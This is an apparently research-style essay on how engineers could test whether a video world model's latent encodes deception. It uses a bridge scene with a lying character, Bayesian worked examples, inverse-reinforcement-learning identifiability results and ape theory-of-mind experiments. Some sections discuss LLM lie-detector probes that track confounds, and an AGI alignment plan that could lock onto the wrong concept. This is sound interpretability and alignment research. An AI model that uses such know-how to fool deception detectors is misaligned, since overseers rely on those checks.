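Earlier conversation seems to help models more than added video frames do. *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (Kang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on films of the party game Werewolf, where the rules and the players' secret moves determine which statements are false. Models could label each statement true, false or neutral. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, correctly labelled 39.4% of the true or false statements, but only 13.4% without the earlier conversation. Its score fell to 38.6% when one video frame was added to the words and to 35.4% with three, although the frames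 did improve its results when neutral statements were also counted.

Today's best models would probably beat these scores, but some of the difficulty comes from the clips. For *What People Choose Not to Say*, Bian, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 29,480 clips of up to 12 seconds from films and Werewolf games. They used AI agents to label how each speaker was handling information, for example by fabricating it, withholding part of it or dodging a question. The agents had the whole video and an independent record of the truth, such as a screenplay, while the models being tested get only the clip. Bian and colleagues point out that different contexts can produce similar clips, so even a correctly labelled clip may not contain enough information to identify its label.

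### Why liars are a special case

Evidence that people can read intentions from ordinary movements doesn't show that they can also read an intention to deceive. Someone who reaches for a bottle usually doesn't care whether others can see what he is about to do. But a liar wants her listener to respond to her as he would to an honest person, so she has a reason to remove any visible difference between her behaviour and an honest person's.

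The lifters also wanted to fool their viewers, and they failed. But a heavy box pulls on the person holding it, who has to lean or fall over. Believing that the planks are rotten doesn't force Mara to change her posture, so she can stand exactly as she would if she thought they were sound.

An intention to deceive might still affect a person's manner through the feelings that come with it. In 1969 the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen argued that liars involuntarily reveal guilt and fear, more through their legs and feet than through their faces, because people control their faces better. But Bond and DePaulo found that viewers who saw only the body or only the face did no better than chance at detecting lies.

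Higher stakes should make leaks more likely, but the evidence is mixed. In experiments that varied how much speakers wanted to succeed, lies were slightly easier to distinguish from truths when the speakers were motivated. Comparisons across separate studies showed no such advantage, but they did show that motivated speakers look less honest. On silent video, viewers judged 46.8% of motivated speakers' statements truthful, compared with 54.4% for unmotivated speakers. Bond and DePaulo's explanation is that people who fear being disbelieved come to look like our idea of a liar, and honest people can have this fear too.

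### A furtive glance

The original clip left the engineer with probabilities of 0.1 for a lie, 0.6 for an honest error and 0.3 for play. Now suppose the clip also shows Mara glancing furtively at the rot before she speaks. Let the probability of such a glance be 0.4 if she is lying and 0.1 otherwise. Then

P(lie | glance) = (0.4 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.04 / 0.13 ≈ 0.31

The glance triples the probability of a lie, though honest error is still the best guess, at 0.46.

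But this assumes that liars don't control their glances. When they glance more often than other people, the absence of a glance lowers the probability of a lie to about 0.07. Once liars learn to glance only as often as everyone else, the probability of a glance is 0.1 whether or not someone is lying, and the probability that Mara is lying is 0.10 whether she glances or not. If liars overcorrected and never glanced at all, a steady gaze would raise the probability of a lie slightly, to 0.11, and a glance would rule it out.

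A ratio of four to one is much higher than Bond and DePaulo's data support. People in those experiments judged 47% of lies and 39% of truths to be lies, a ratio of about 1.2. If the engineer treats honest error and play like the truths in those experiments, an average viewer's judgment that "she's lying" should raise the engineer's probability of deception from 0.10 to only 0.12.

In real footage, something about Mara herself made her glance at the planks, whereas in a generated scene she glances because the model learned that glances go with high values of the latent. It may have learned this from real liars, but also from films, where actors play liars in ways that audiences will recognize. Levine (2018) notes that people everywhere believe that liars avoid eye contact and act nervous.

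Theories of deception can change many verdicts without making them more accurate. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, had four language models judge 700 written statements using source material on one of seven theories of deception. The models were right 54.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as without the theories. But the share of statements they judged truthful ranged from 32% to 88%, depending on the theory.

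If Mara glances furtively whenever the engineers clamp the latent, they have learned that the latent is associated with a stereotype of lying. But a latent for nervousness would have the same association, perhaps a stronger one. Suppose a nervousness latent would produce the glance in 80% of scenes and a deception latent in 40%. The glance then favours nervousness by two to one, even though it makes Mara look like a liar. To separate the two, the engineers would need scenes in which people are nervous but honest, or calm but lying.

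Lie detectors for language models have a similar problem. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, often respond to things that merely tend to accompany lies. A detector built on a nervousness latent would flag an honest witness on her first day in court and miss a practised swindler. And if a model had learned how practised swindlers behave, a latent for deception might produce no glance, and Mara would look Tom in the eye and tell him that the bridge was sound, as she did in the original clip.

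## What longer sequences add

The clip at the bridge lasts a few seconds. A longer one could show what Mara did before Tom arrived and what she does once he is on the planks. People often use such evidence to settle questions about each other's motives, and engineers can generate longer clips up to the model's limit.

### Before and after the bridge

Suppose the scene now begins that morning. Mara kneels at the edge of the bridge and presses her thumb into a plank, and the wood crumbles. Hours later Tom comes up the path, and the original clip follows.

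The new footage is strong evidence against honest error, but doesn't rule it out. Mara may have forgotten, or a warden may have told her at noon that he had replaced the planks. The footage doesn't help distinguish lying from acting, because an actress would also check the set before sending a colleague across it.

In a longer sequence, a plank breaks and Tom falls. In one version, Mara walks off with the bag he left on the bank. In another, she climbs down after him and pulls him out.

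An engineer might judge the likelihood of each addition as follows. The numbers are invented, and those for the two endings apply only if Tom falls, which is assumed to be equally likely on every reading.

| Added footage | If she is lying | If she is mistaken | If they are acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara tests the planks that morning | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| She takes the bag | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
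| She tries to save Tom | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Starting from the earlier probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, Bayes' rule gives:

| What the engineer has seen | Lie | Honest error | Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original clip | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| The clip and the morning | 22% | 13% | 65% |
| The clip, the morning and the theft | 57% | 1% | 42% |
| The clip, the morning and the rescue | 9% | 34% | 57% |

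The extra footage helps a lot, but it still leaves more than one explanation open. The morning scene makes play the best guess, at odds of three to one over lying. The theft makes lying the best guess, though there is still a good chance that Mara is playing a thief. After the rescue, lying is about as likely as it was at the start. A liar might well save Tom if she had only wanted him to fetch the doctor, or if she lost her nerve when she heard him scream.

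The theft is also better evidence of what Mara wanted than of what she believed. She could have thought the bridge was sound and still stolen from the man after he fell through it.

More footage of the crime would soon make honest error implausible, since it would require a new coincidence at each turn. Play-acting is harder to rule out. A good actress following a script about a theft would also hide the bag or lie to the police, so these events are about as likely whether the theft is real or acted. To distinguish the two, the engineer would need to see something outside the script, such as Mara and Tom having tea afterwards. Films usually leave that out, and a model that learned from films might too.

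### Working backwards from a path

A theory of how people act could replace the invented likelihoods. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposes one by analogy with vision. Computer graphics turns a scene into an image, and vision works back from the image to the scene. Similarly, planning turns a goal into actions, so an observer can work back from the actions to the goal.

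The observer starts with a list of possible goals. For each goal, the model calculates the expected cost of getting there after each available move. It assumes that the agent usually makes the best move but sometimes doesn't, with

P(move) ∝ exp(β × value of the move)

where the value is the negative of the expected cost, and a higher β means a more reliable planner. Bayes' rule then gives

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

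In the first experiment, 16 people watched 99 short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three possible goals, A, B and C. The experimenters told them the dots were aliens. Each animation paused before the alien reached its goal, and people rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes, the shortest way to B was through a gap in a wall. If an alien walked around the wall instead, people thought it less likely to be heading for B.

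The researchers compared people's ratings with several versions of the model. The ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with a version in which the alien could change its goal along the way, but only 0.82 with a version in which the goal was fixed. But a simple rule that uses only the alien's last move scored 0.96, because on most paths the rule and the model make similar predictions. Their predictions differ when the latest moves fit A and B equally well. In two such cases, people still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because the alien had earlier ignored the gap. So people do use the whole path, although a high correlation alone is weak evidence of this.

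A second experiment is closer to what the engineers would do with a longer clip. People saw more of each path and then judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. Their judgments correlated at 0.95 with the version of the model that let goals change and at 0.57 with the version that kept the goal fixed. People evidently didn't assume that the alien had always been heading for the place where it ended up. Similarly, a theft at the end of a scene doesn't show that Mara had planned it when she spoke.

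These correlations measure how well the model predicts people's judgments, so they don't show that those judgments are correct. The model also assumes that the agent knows its surroundings. Applied to the bridge, it would assume that Mara knows about the rot and therefore rule out honest error.

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, dropped that assumption. In their example, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it, looks around the corner of a building, sees a Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Observers conclude that he most wanted Mexican food and believed the Mexican truck was around the corner, although no Mexican truck ever appears. The model reaches the same conclusion by computing what the student can see from each position, how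 that would change his beliefs, and which walks would then be worth the effort.

If the film stopped at the corner, viewers could conclude that the student simply prefers Lebanese food. The longer sequence rules this out by showing him walk back. A detour by Mara to the next bridge would be informative in the same way.

But the student isn't trying to mislead anyone watching, whereas a liar who expects an audience can choose her route for its effect on them. The method is also limited to the explanations on its list, so if the list leaves out rehearsals, it will classify an actress who takes the detour as a liar. More recent systems still work this way. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) describes one that uses a language model to estimate how likely each action is, then selects the hypothesis that best fits the whole sequence.

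### What a complete record leaves open

Suppose the footage never ran out and an observer knew Mara's complete policy, meaning what she would do in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even the policy doesn't determine what she wants.

They divide an agent into two parts. The reward function R gives how much the agent values each action in each situation. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An explanation of a policy π is any pair for which p(R) = π. Their first theorem states that for every policy π and reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof takes one line, since p can ignore the reward function and always produce π.

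The lie and the honest error at the bridge are two pairs of this kind. In the lie, Mara wants the bag and plans well. In the honest error, she wants Tom to be safe but plans with a false belief, having trusted the warden. The theorem also allows a third pair, in which Mara wants Tom to be safe and always does whatever is worst for him.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out silly ones like that last one, if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair of planner and reward function. Given the policy, a very short program can produce an agent that wants nothing and just follows the policy, one that wants only to do exactly what it does, or one that hates everything it does and always picks the worst option. These pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be. Changing the sign of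 both the reward function and the planner adds almost nothing to the program's length, so a Mara who wants the bag and plans well is about as simple as one who wants to avoid having it and plans perfectly badly. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the explanations people find reasonable are more complex than the silly ones, because they have to describe human biases in detail.

The theorem assumes that the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly, and it does not restrict the planner. The simplicity argument also requires a programming language in which operations such as changing a sign are short. Watching the agent in more environments would not solve the problem, because a strange planner can fit its behavior in all of them.

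This matters less for Mara than it may seem, because everyone starts with some assumptions about how people plan. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about each other's motives, and infer from this that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. One such assumption might be that people usually take sensible steps towards what they want. Given assumptions like this, an observer could easily tell from Mara's complete policy whether she was lying or honestly mistaken, since she would stop her own daughter from crossing only if she were lying.

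The verdict then depends on the observer's assumptions. An observer who assumes that people never forget what they have seen will call Mara a liar as soon as she touches the rotten plank. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) states that inferences about what an agent wants can be highly sensitive to errors in the assumed model of its behaviour.

### Watching in two settings

If the observer does know how the agent plans, seeing it in a second setting can help a great deal. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies agents that choose optimally except for a known amount of randomness, λ, which is formally modeled as a bonus for keeping choices varied. The observer knows how actions change the world and knows the discount factor γ, which is how much a reward one step away counts compared with the same reward now.

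Even then, one policy leaves the reward function open. For any function v that assigns a value to each state, the reward function

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

makes π the optimal policy. So there is one free number for every state. The observer sees which actions the agent prefers but can't tell whether it values an action for its own sake or for what comes later.

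For example, suppose Mara often carries Tom's bag on the way to the bridge. She may enjoy helping, which is worth 2 to her immediately. Or she may get nothing from carrying the bag but expect to steal it one step later, which is worth 4. If γ is 0.5, carrying the bag is worth 2 in either case. If λ is 1 and not carrying the bag is worth 0, then with either motive she carries it e²/(1 + e²) ≈ 88% of the time.

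Suppose Tom's brother will be waiting at the bridge, so nobody can steal the bag. The helpful Mara still carries it 88% of the time, but the thief has no reason to and does so only 50% of the time. A change in patience would also distinguish them. If γ were 0.9, carrying the bag would be worth 3.6 to the thief, and she would do it 97% of the time.

The second theorem of Cao and colleagues makes this general. Suppose two agents have the same reward function but different discount factors, or face worlds in which actions have different effects. Their policies then determine the reward function up to a constant if the two settings differ enough. (Adding the same amount to every reward changes no choices.) To differ enough, the settings must be such that

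w(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ_s′ P̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′)

can hold for all states and actions only if w or w̃ is constant. The tildes mark the second setting. With more than a few actions, there are many more equations than unknowns, so the condition is often easy to meet. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three agents.

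This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because Cao and colleagues assume that the planner is known, and their result depends largely on that assumption. They also assume that agents act optimally in the world as it is. If Mara trusts the warden, her actions suit a world in which the planks are sound, so an observer who applies the theorem to her may conclude that she wants Tom to fall. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats an agent's beliefs about the world as another unknown that can be only partly inferred from behaviour.

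Several reward functions can fit the same behaviour, and Rawat and Rust's survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still counts this among the main challenges for both economics and machine learning. Unlike economists, the engineers can make the model generate both settings, for instance as matched pairs of scenes. But they would have only a sample of clips from each setting, and both theorems assume that the complete policies are known.

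### Where the extra footage comes from

A longer film of a real Mara records more of what she does. When a generated scene is extended, the model generates the additional events, and the clamped latent may determine only a small part of them. Other latents determine whether the scene is a crime story, whether Tom has a bag, and what sort of person Mara is.

Suppose that Mara steals the bag in 20% of scenes if the clamped latent encodes deception, and in 16% if it encodes only "someone gives a false assurance", because stories with false assurances often turn into crime stories. The theft then favours the hypothesis that the latent encodes deception by only 1.25 to 1, even though it raised the probability that Mara was lying from 22% to 57%. The engineers can therefore learn a lot about the character from a longer scene but very little about the latent. On the next run, with the latent clamped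 at the same value, Mara may rescue Tom instead. The engineers would learn more about the latent by counting how often each ending occurs when it is high and when it is low.

The model may also lose information about the facts as the scene goes on. Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, measured this in a world model for a simulated car. They trained a probe to detect obstacles from the model's latents, then had the model predict 15 steps ahead without new images in 100 sequences with an obstacle and 100 without. The table gives the probe's AUC, the probability that it scores a random case with an obstacle above a random case without one. Guessing would give 0.5.

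| State of the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| With the current image | 0.85 |
| 1 imagined step | 0.79 |
| 5 imagined steps | 0.77 |
| 10 imagined steps | 0.74 |
| 15 imagined steps | 0.71 |

The model had five components that separately predicted the next state. Disagreement between them is supposed to indicate uncertainty, but it distinguished the two kinds of sequence no better than chance (0.52). When the researchers removed the direct information about where obstacles were, the car avoided none of them.

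The experiment used a single trained model and concerned obstacles rather than minds. Kwon and colleagues also trained the probe on states informed by images, so it may work less well on imagined ones. They reply that a fixed mismatch between the two kinds of state would lower the score once, whereas the score they measured kept falling. This is reasonable, but the mismatch could also grow as imagined states drift further from those informed by images. They say the clean test would be to train a new probe on imagined states.

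*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) reports that imagined sequences often stay visually fluent while they drift away from how the world works. If something similar happens with social facts, a long scene would be easy to misread. Suppose Mara tests the rotten planks in the morning and later walks onto the bridge herself. She may have forgotten about the rot, or the model may no longer be representing it, and the picture might not show which. Clamping would keep the suspected deception latent at its value, but it would not preserve everything else the story depends on.

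### Can video models stage a social scene?

*SVBench* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether video generators can produce the behaviour that a social situation calls for. Its prompts are based on thirty classic psychology experiments and describe the situation but not the expected outcome. In one, a woman repeatedly fails to reach a pen under a table while a boy watches, and a good video shows the boy helping her.

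In the main test, eight generators made videos of fifteen experiments, each short enough to fit into a clip of 5 to 10 seconds. An AI judge answered five yes-or-no questions about each video, including whether it reproduced the experiment, whether people behaved coherently and whether it looked plausible. Sora 2 Pro scored 79.6% overall, Veo 3.1 scored 72.4%, and the weakest model scored 27.6%. These scores may somewhat overstate social understanding, because a video gets credit for looking plausible even if the behaviour is wrong, and human raters were stricter than the AI judge about whether the logic of the experiment was right. In one failure, a woman was supposed to look at a drawer so that a man would follow her gaze. Instead, the two talked and looked at each other, which was believable but had nothing to do with the drawer.

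The other fifteen experiments need several events in sequence, so Peng and colleagues left them out of the main test. The excluded experiments include all five on reasoning about mental states, such as the Sally-Anne test, in which a character looks for an object where she left it because she didn't see someone move it. One of the five tests telling intentional actions from accidental ones, and another excluded experiment tests detecting deception. The engineers would need such sequences to separate the three readings of the bridge scene. Generators have improved since 2025, but the tests by Li and colleagues suggest that they still have difficulty matching behaviour to a mental state.

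Engineers might also want an AI system to review all this footage. *SocialReasonBench* (2026) tested eight models on clips from story games in which the player's choices change the outcome. The models did relatively well at recognizing intentions and predicting behaviour, but they struggled to identify what had led to an event or what would have happened otherwise. An AI reviewer might therefore readily call Mara a thief when she takes the bag, but be much less reliable on whether she would have sent Tom across if he had left the bag at home.

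## Counterfactual variants and paired contrasts

The engineers could make pairs of clips that differ in only one thing, rather than longer clips. They can do this in two ways.

They can clamp the latent at a high value and generate the scene at the bridge, then clamp it at a low value and generate the scene again with the same random numbers and the same values for the other latents. The second clip is a counterfactual variant of the first. Since only the latent changed, it must have caused any difference between the clips.

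Engineers can also film two scenes, show each to the model, and compare the values it infers for the latent. The scenes form a paired contrast if they differ in one mental state and in as little else as possible. Here the engineers know whether Mara is lying, because they wrote the story.

Variants show how the latent affects the scenes the model generates, while paired contrasts show what the latent responds to when the model interprets a scene. The two can differ, as recognition and generation could in the digit network. An alarm for lies would depend on interpretation, so paired contrasts test more directly whether it would work.

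Another drawback of variants is that "keeping the rest the same" is ambiguous. Suppose the latent does encode deception, and the engineers lower it but hold Mara's words fixed. The model can then make her mistaken, or make her an actress, without changing any pixels, so the engineers might wrongly conclude that the latent does nothing. If they let her words change, she will probably say "Don't, it's rotten." That change would fit a latent for deception, but also one for false statements or for people coming to harm.

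Sometimes a variant would be more informative. The model might show Mara saying the same sentence, but with a notice reading "Repaired" now hanging from the handrail. She would then have a reason to believe what she says, but her statement would still be false, which is hard to explain if the engineers have only turned down a latent for false statements. The engineers can't count on getting such a clip, but with paired contrasts they can choose scenes where one candidate concept applies and another doesn't.

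### Four candidates and four scenes

Suppose the latent might encode deception, a false statement, a furtive manner, or harm to the hearer. All four are common in footage of swindlers, so the footage that first drew the engineers' attention to the latent can't show which one it encodes. The engineers write four new scenes to tell them apart.

In the sincere-mistake variant, a warden tells Mara that he has replaced the bridge's planks. She calmly tells Tom that the bridge is sound, but a plank breaks and Tom injures his ankle.

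In the misleading-truth variant, Mara tests the planks in the morning and the wood crumbles. When Tom arrives, she looks around furtively and says "I've crossed it myself", which she did ten years ago. He walks on and injures his ankle.

In the calm lie variant, she again finds the rot in the morning, but this time she looks Tom in the eye and says the bridge is sound. He injures his ankle in this version too.

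In the party lie, Mara orders a cake for Tom's surprise party. When he asks whether anything is happening on Saturday, she says "Nothing" and stuffs the guest list into her pocket. He makes other plans, which his friends have to undo, but the party delights him.

The table gives the value each candidate predicts for the latent. The last column lists the candidates that a scene rules out if the latent takes the value the deception candidate predicts.

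| Scene | Deception | False statement | Furtive manner | Harm to the hearer | Removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere mistake | Low | High | Low | High | False statement, harm |
| Misleading truth | High | Low | High | High | False statement |
| Calm lie | High | High | Low | High | Furtive manner |
| Party lie | High | High | High | Low | Harm |

If the latent is low for the sincere mistake and high for the other three scenes, deception is the only one of the four candidates that fits. No combination of the three rivals would fit either, because the statement is false, Mara is calm and Tom gets hurt in both the sincere mistake and the calm lie. A latent that depended only on those features would have the same value in both scenes.

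A latent that is low for the party lie but otherwise follows deception may encode harmful deception. One that is low only for the sincere mistake and the misleading truth may encode lying, since Mara's misleading remark about her earlier crossing is true. The engineers could keep either latent under a more accurate name.

They would need many scenes of each kind, with different people and places. Otherwise, a high value for the party lie might only mean that the latent responds to cake.

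### The rule that survives

The model receives only picture and sound. If the sincere mistake and the calm lie had been the same clip, it would have had no basis for inferring different values. So the engineers had to make the difference in Mara's beliefs visible, which they did by showing her testing the planks in one scene and talking to the warden in the other.

But this creates a new rival explanation, that the latent might encode "someone tests the planks, then says they are sound". That rule fails for the misleading truth and the party lie, but a wider one fits all four scenes: one person is present at an event and later speaks to someone who was absent, and the listener then acts as if the event had not happened. A camera can record every part of this sequence. If the engineers add a rehearsal in which both characters hold scripts, the rule needs only another clause about scripts to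 account for it.

Povinelli (2020), in *Can Comparative Psychology Crack its Toughest Nut?*, makes this objection to decades of research, including his own, on whether chimpanzees understand that others have minds. To judge that a man can see it, a chimpanzee has to notice visible signs, such as a face turned towards it. But a chimpanzee that notices these signs can also learn what tends to follow them. It might go straight from "his face is towards me" to "he will hand over food if I beg", or it might think "he can see me" in between. It begs either way, so researchers can't tell from the begging whether it thought about what the man could see.

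The one-step route can be sophisticated. In *Chimpanzee minds*, Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk suggest that chimpanzees form general categories of behaviour. A chimpanzee could group many cases of pursed lips and bristling hair under "threat display" and expect a charge to follow, without thinking about anyone's anger.

Povinelli's chimpanzees readily begged from a person who faced them and ignored one who had turned away. But when one person wore a blindfold over the eyes and another wore one over the mouth, they initially begged from both about equally. He concluded that they were responding to posture and faces, not to seeing. When a philosopher asked him whether success would have shown that they understood seeing, Povinelli had no answer, but he later decided that it would not have. His claim covers only experiments in which an animal has to predict what someone will do. He thinks these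 can't provide unique evidence that chimpanzees have concepts of mental states, though he allows that chimpanzees may have and use such concepts.

The engineers face the same difficulty, with the latent's value in place of the begging. The latent's response to visible cues doesn't rule out that it encodes deception, because a latent that did encode deception would have to respond to them too. The engineers need to know how it responds when the cues change.

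### The goggles experiment

Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, used this idea to propose training a chimpanzee with one set of cues for a mental state, then testing it with another. If the chimpanzee kept responding correctly, and the mental state was the only plausible thing the two sets had in common, that would be evidence that it had the concept.

First, chimpanzees would put on two pairs of goggles, one with red rims and one with blue. One pair would be opaque and the other translucent, with the colours reversed for half the animals. From a distance, only the rims would distinguish the pairs, and the chimpanzees would never see anyone else wearing them.

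Next, they would learn to find food in one of four containers. One trainer would watch someone hide the food while another was out of the room. Each trainer would then point to a container, and only the one who had watched would be worth trusting.

On occasional test trials, both trainers would stay, one in red-rimmed goggles and one in blue-rimmed goggles. A chimpanzee that trusted the trainer in translucent goggles would have to be using its own experience of looking through the goggles, not what it had seen people do while wearing them. The reward on these trials would not depend on choosing the right trainer, so the animal could not learn the answer during the test.

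Heyes asked other researchers to look for flaws in the design, and said it would be very surprising if there were none. Karg (2015) notes that Povinelli and Vonk later refined it. Karg also reports that some theorists doubt any experiment will ever separate reasoning about minds from responding to behaviour, since behaviour is the only evidence of another's mental state.

Early results were mixed. Chimpanzees did not prefer to beg from a person whose mask or visor they knew was see-through. But when competing for food, they tried to steal it from behind an opaque screen rather than from behind an identical-looking one they had previously seen through.

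Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent’s action*, adapted the idea to false beliefs. They tested 29 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and 4 orangutans. Each ape spent about five minutes with a white cloth barrier while an experimenter moved food and other objects behind it. The cloth was opaque for 23 apes and translucent at close range for the other 24, but the two barriers looked the same from afar.

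The next day, after a short reminder, all the apes watched the same video. A person in an ape costume hides an object in one of two boxes while a man watches. The man hurries behind the barrier. The costumed person moves the object to the other box, then takes it out and leaves with it. The man comes back and reaches between the boxes for six seconds without choosing either. An ape should expect him to try the first box if it thinks he saw nothing from behind the barrier, but it has no reason to expect him to try either box if it thinks he saw everything.

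The researchers tracked the apes' eyes and calculated

score = (time looking at the first box − time looking at the second) / total time looking at either

An ape that looked at the first box for two seconds and the second for one would score 1/3. Apes that had experienced the opaque barrier favoured the first box significantly more than apes that had experienced the translucent one (P = 0.033). The opaque-barrier group also favoured it more than chance would predict (P = 0.019), while the translucent-barrier group did not (P = 0.42).

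This paired contrast is clever because the two groups watched exactly the same video, and the visible difference was in what the apes had experienced the day before. But the statistical evidence is modest. Only 30 of the 47 apes looked at either box during the six seconds, and the box they looked at first did not differ between the groups (P = 0.46). Kano and colleagues had also begun with a black barrier for some apes, but dropped it because one chimpanzee was afraid of it and the translucent version was hard to see through. In the trials they analysed, these apes performed much like the others. A similar experiment with 18-month-old children, using blindfolds, had also found the predicted difference. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* suggests that the ability may not be widespread among animals.

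### Seeing, or an unblocked line

Even if the effect is real, it may not show that apes understand seeing. An ape could have learned whether the cloth blocks the straight line between a person's eyes and an object, then applied a rule it already knew, that people look for things in the last place to which they had an unblocked line. Kano and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but reply that the old rule, "people search where they last saw a thing", can't easily explain why two groups expected different things from identical actions. They also cite an argument from earlier work with children, that someone in this situation learns how a barrier affects their own ability to see and applies this to others.

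In *Seeing Through &lt;seeing through&gt;*, Henley and Povinelli (2020) think the simpler rule is enough. They lay out the reasoning that Kano and colleagues would have to attribute to an ape, then delete every step that mentions seeing. The remaining steps still predict where the ape will look.

They also imagine showing an ape an empty frame. The ape learns that objects stay in view when someone passes them behind the frame. The experimenter then turns the frame edge-on, so the ape can no longer look through it. A man is on one side and a banana is on the other. The ape only has to remember that the frame is empty to work out that nothing blocks the line between the man and the banana. Henley and Povinelli argue that the same reasoning applies to the translucent cloth.

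I think they are right that the experiment doesn't require a concept of seeing.

 

But the remaining rule is a much better approximation of seeing than "his face is towards me" was. It fails only in special cases, such as when a man has a clear line of sight to the box but is daydreaming.

The engineers could run a goggles experiment on their world model. They would train it on footage without people, shot through red-framed and blue-framed screens, with one colour marking clear screens and the other opaque ones. Then they would show it two clips that differ only in the colour of the screen's frame. In both, Mara stands behind the screen while a plank crumbles on the far side, and later tells Tom that the bridge is sound. If the latent is higher when the frame colour is the one for clear screens, the model can't be relying on how people behave around red or blue frames. To test the rule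 about unblocked lines, the engineers could add a clip in which Mara is behind the clear screen but asleep.

Closed eyes are also a visible cue, so a critic could extend the rule again to cover them, but a rule that has to be extended after every test did not predict the results. Suppose a latent for deception would respond correctly to each new kind of scene with probability 0.9, and a narrow rule would do so only by luck, with probability 0.5. Ten correct responses would then favour the deception latent over the narrow rule by (0.9/0.5)¹⁰, or about 357 to 1.

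Povinelli would reply that the rule may be broad. An animal that has learned about blocked lines in general can handle walls, curtains and goggles without adding to the rule. He also points out that experimenters need materials familiar enough for the animal to understand but new enough that its old rules don't apply, and that they have no principled way to find this balance. The balance is even harder to find for a model trained on millions of hours of video, since the engineers may not know what those videos contain. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* likewise treats confusing mental states with behavioural rules as one of the main difficulties of testing without language.

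Another approach is to look at how the cues connect to the responses. *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* describes the psychologist Andrew Whiten's "intervening variable" proposal as the closest thing to a criterion that both sides could accept. If there are six signs that someone has seen something and five ways to respond, an animal with a separate rule for each combination needs 30 links. If all six signs feed into one variable that drives all five responses, it needs only 11. The more cues and responses there are, the more plausible the single variable becomes. The engineers can check for such a variable directly because they can read the latent. But finding one would not by itself settle what it encodes, because it could still stand for an unblocked line of sight.

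### One picture, two states of mind

The benchmark by Li and colleagues is the closest existing test of counterfactual variants for mental states. It has 744 prompts, two for each of 372 images. Each pair uses the same image but changes the mental state described in the text.

Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each video showed the action that fitted the mental state. Its judgments matched those of the majority of ten human experts 92% of the time on a sample of 100 videos. The best generator, Veo 3.1, was right 59.5% of the time overall, with similar scores for beliefs (58.3%), perceptions (58.6%) and desires (61.6%).

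Even the best score is less impressive than it looks. A generator that always sends a man to the box that really holds his things, whatever he believes, would be right when his belief is true and wrong when it is false. It would therefore score 50% on pairs that contrast the two cases. Li and colleagues call this tendency omniscient bias, but they don't give a separate figure for how often it occurs.

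Scoring whole pairs would expose such a generator, because it would never get both videos right. However, the paper's pair results are inconsistent with its main table. A generator's accuracy should equal the share of pairs with both videos right plus half the share with one right, so it can't be lower than the share with both right. Yet the paper reports that Wan 2.6 got both right in 51.1% of pairs with an overall accuracy of 39.0%, and that Kling got both right in 50.0% with an accuracy of 47.2%. The pair results may cover only some of the images, but the main table is the safer source.

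Veo 3.1's accuracy of 59.5% in the table means it got both videos right in at least 19% of pairs (2 × 59.5 − 100). The other ten generators all scored below 50%, so their correct videos could all have come from pairs with only one video right.

Li and colleagues began with more than 2,000 candidate cases and checked, among other things, whether a video could show the difference between the two states of mind. The check makes sense for a benchmark, since nobody could score a pair in which both people should behave identically, but it excludes the hardest cases. The benchmark can include a man who reaches left because he believes his things are in the left box, but not Mara, who says "It's sound" whether she is lying or trusts the warden. A perfect score would therefore show that a generator can turn a mental state into behaviour when the two are closely linked, but not that anyone could infer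 the mental state from the behaviour when they aren't.

### Finding "human flourishing" in labelled videos

Paired contrasts also matter for proposals to give an AI system its goals. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, Byrnes describes a plan in which engineers take an AGI that has already learned about the world, find the part of its world model that represents human flourishing, and edit the system to value that concept very highly. He compares this to a person who suddenly becomes fascinated by the moon and would be horrified if someone tried to blow it up. He has no strong reason to think the plan would fail, but he doesn't claim it would work.

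Engineers could look for the right latent by having the system watch YouTube videos and recording which neurons are active when someone says "human flourishing". Byrnes has also suggested that people label the videos second by second, marking good examples of flourishing as well as the moments when someone says the words. This amounts to a very large, loosely matched contrast between labelled and unlabelled footage.

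Byrnes himself notes that the neurons might represent a person saying the words "human flourishing", or even a person saying them in a YouTube video. Suppose the labellers mark 1,000 seconds of footage, 700 because someone says the words and 300 because the footage shows people living well. A latent for the words would be active in at least 700 of those seconds. A latent for flourishing might be active in the other 300 but only a few of the 700, since footage of someone saying the phrase often just shows a lecture hall. Engineers who picked the latent that best matched the labels would wrongly pick the one for the words, and the system would then value hearing people say the phrase.

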